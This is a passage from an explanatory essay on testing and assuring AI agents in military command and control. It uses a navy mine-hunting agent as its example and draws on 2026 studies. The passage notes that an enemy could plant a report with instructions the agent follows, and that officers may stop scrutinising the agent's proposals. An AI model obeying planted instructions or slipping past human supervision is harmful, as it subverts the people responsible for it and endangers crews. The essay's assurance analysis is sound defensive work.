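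Defenders can reply that a written property is easier to correct than an operator's unstated judgement. Once someone notices that a model is predicting costs, for example, developers can give it a better target. This is a good reason to write properties down, but someone still has to notice the mistake. Doctors, sailors and others who know the work are more likely to notice it than the engineers who chose the property, which is a reason to involve them before testing starts.

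### General-purpose models and agents

Engineers designed most of these methods for narrow components such as the mine classifier, which gives one answer for each image. An agent built on a general-purpose model can choose its own steps, use other software and write code. Armed forces already want such agents. One of the seven priority projects in the Department of War's strategy is "Agent Network", which covers work from planning campaigns to carrying out attacks. The department launched the project in June 2026 and promised rigorous testing.

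In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current methods could support such promises. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found that the practices rest on eight assumptions and that agents weaken all of them. They did not test any agents, and secret programmes may have better methods.

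Several of the problems would arise if the navy gave its mine-hunting vessel an agent to plan searches, direct underwater vehicles and write programs to sort the results.

- **Inputs.** The agent decides which charts and reports to read, so testers cannot list its inputs in advance. An enemy could plant a report containing instructions that the agent follows.
- **Repeatability.** The same request can produce different plans, and each step affects the next. If a plan has 20 steps, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the whole plan has only an 82 per cent chance. In practice an early mistake may also make later ones more likely.
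- **Memory.** The agent may store a guess on Monday and treat it as an observation on Tuesday. Its software version has not changed, so nothing prompts a new test.
- **Goals.** If the agent moves a search area down its list, it may have responded sensibly to new intelligence or misunderstood its orders. An observer may be unable to tell which.
- **Combinations.** One agent may produce a good search route and another a good battery schedule, but the two may assume different starting times.

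Safety cases face similar problems. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that developers discover many of a general-purpose model's abilities only after training, and that the supplier may update the model outside the owner's control. Evaluators may also have no correct answer to compare with the model's output. They can check a report of a mine against whether one is there, but two competent officers may disagree about the best search plan. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, makes the same point about open-ended answers in general.

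York's BIG argument allows for general-purpose models, but that part is its least developed. The existing methods therefore apply to agents only if developers make narrower claims. The mine-hunting agent might be reliable enough to propose routes in one harbour, from an approved list of sources, for an officer to check, but no collection of tests could show that it is safe for mine warfare in general. Richard and colleagues likewise conclude that the published methods cannot support broad claims about a whole system, but may support narrower ones as they mature.

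Algorithmic assurance would have to cover whole sequences of actions. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) notes that most methods for verifying neural networks deal with limited properties of a model, not with what an agent does over many steps. Testers would need to repeat each task, as they would for any language model, but also check the steps the agent took to reach its answer, report how much the results vary, and set expiry dates for their evidence.

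Separate software could block dangerous actions, as it does on many robots. For example, it could refuse any route that takes a crewed ship through unsearched water. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) finds that systems built on general-purpose models usually lack both formally approved operating conditions and a verified program that takes over when the system is outside those conditions.

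Code is easier to check than plans, because engineers can examine a finished program before it runs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists proofs about AI-written code as a promising method, although it found that current techniques could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced models. Such proofs are still useful only if engineers choose the right property to prove. Suppose the agent writes a filter that removes every object shorter than half a metre, to reduce false alarms. Engineers could prove that the filter does this, and it would still discard a 40-centimetre mine.

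Socio-technical assurance would have to show that people can supervise agents at the speed the agents work. If an officer approves nearly everything the mine-hunting agent proposes, the proposals may be good, or the officer may have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues recommend recording rejections and the reasons for them, but otherwise leave the assurance of human supervision to future research. The navy would also need to decide who must renew the agent's test evidence and which tools the agent may use, since it can do anything those tools allow.

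The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a Danish-led guide written with 49 contributors from around the world, recommends testing how well people understand a system and deciding how long they may use it before another review. It predicts that AI agents will require changes to some of its advice.

Some of these measures would make agents less useful. Wiping the mine-hunting agent's memory before each mission would help keep its old test results valid, but it would also erase what the agent had learned about the harbour.
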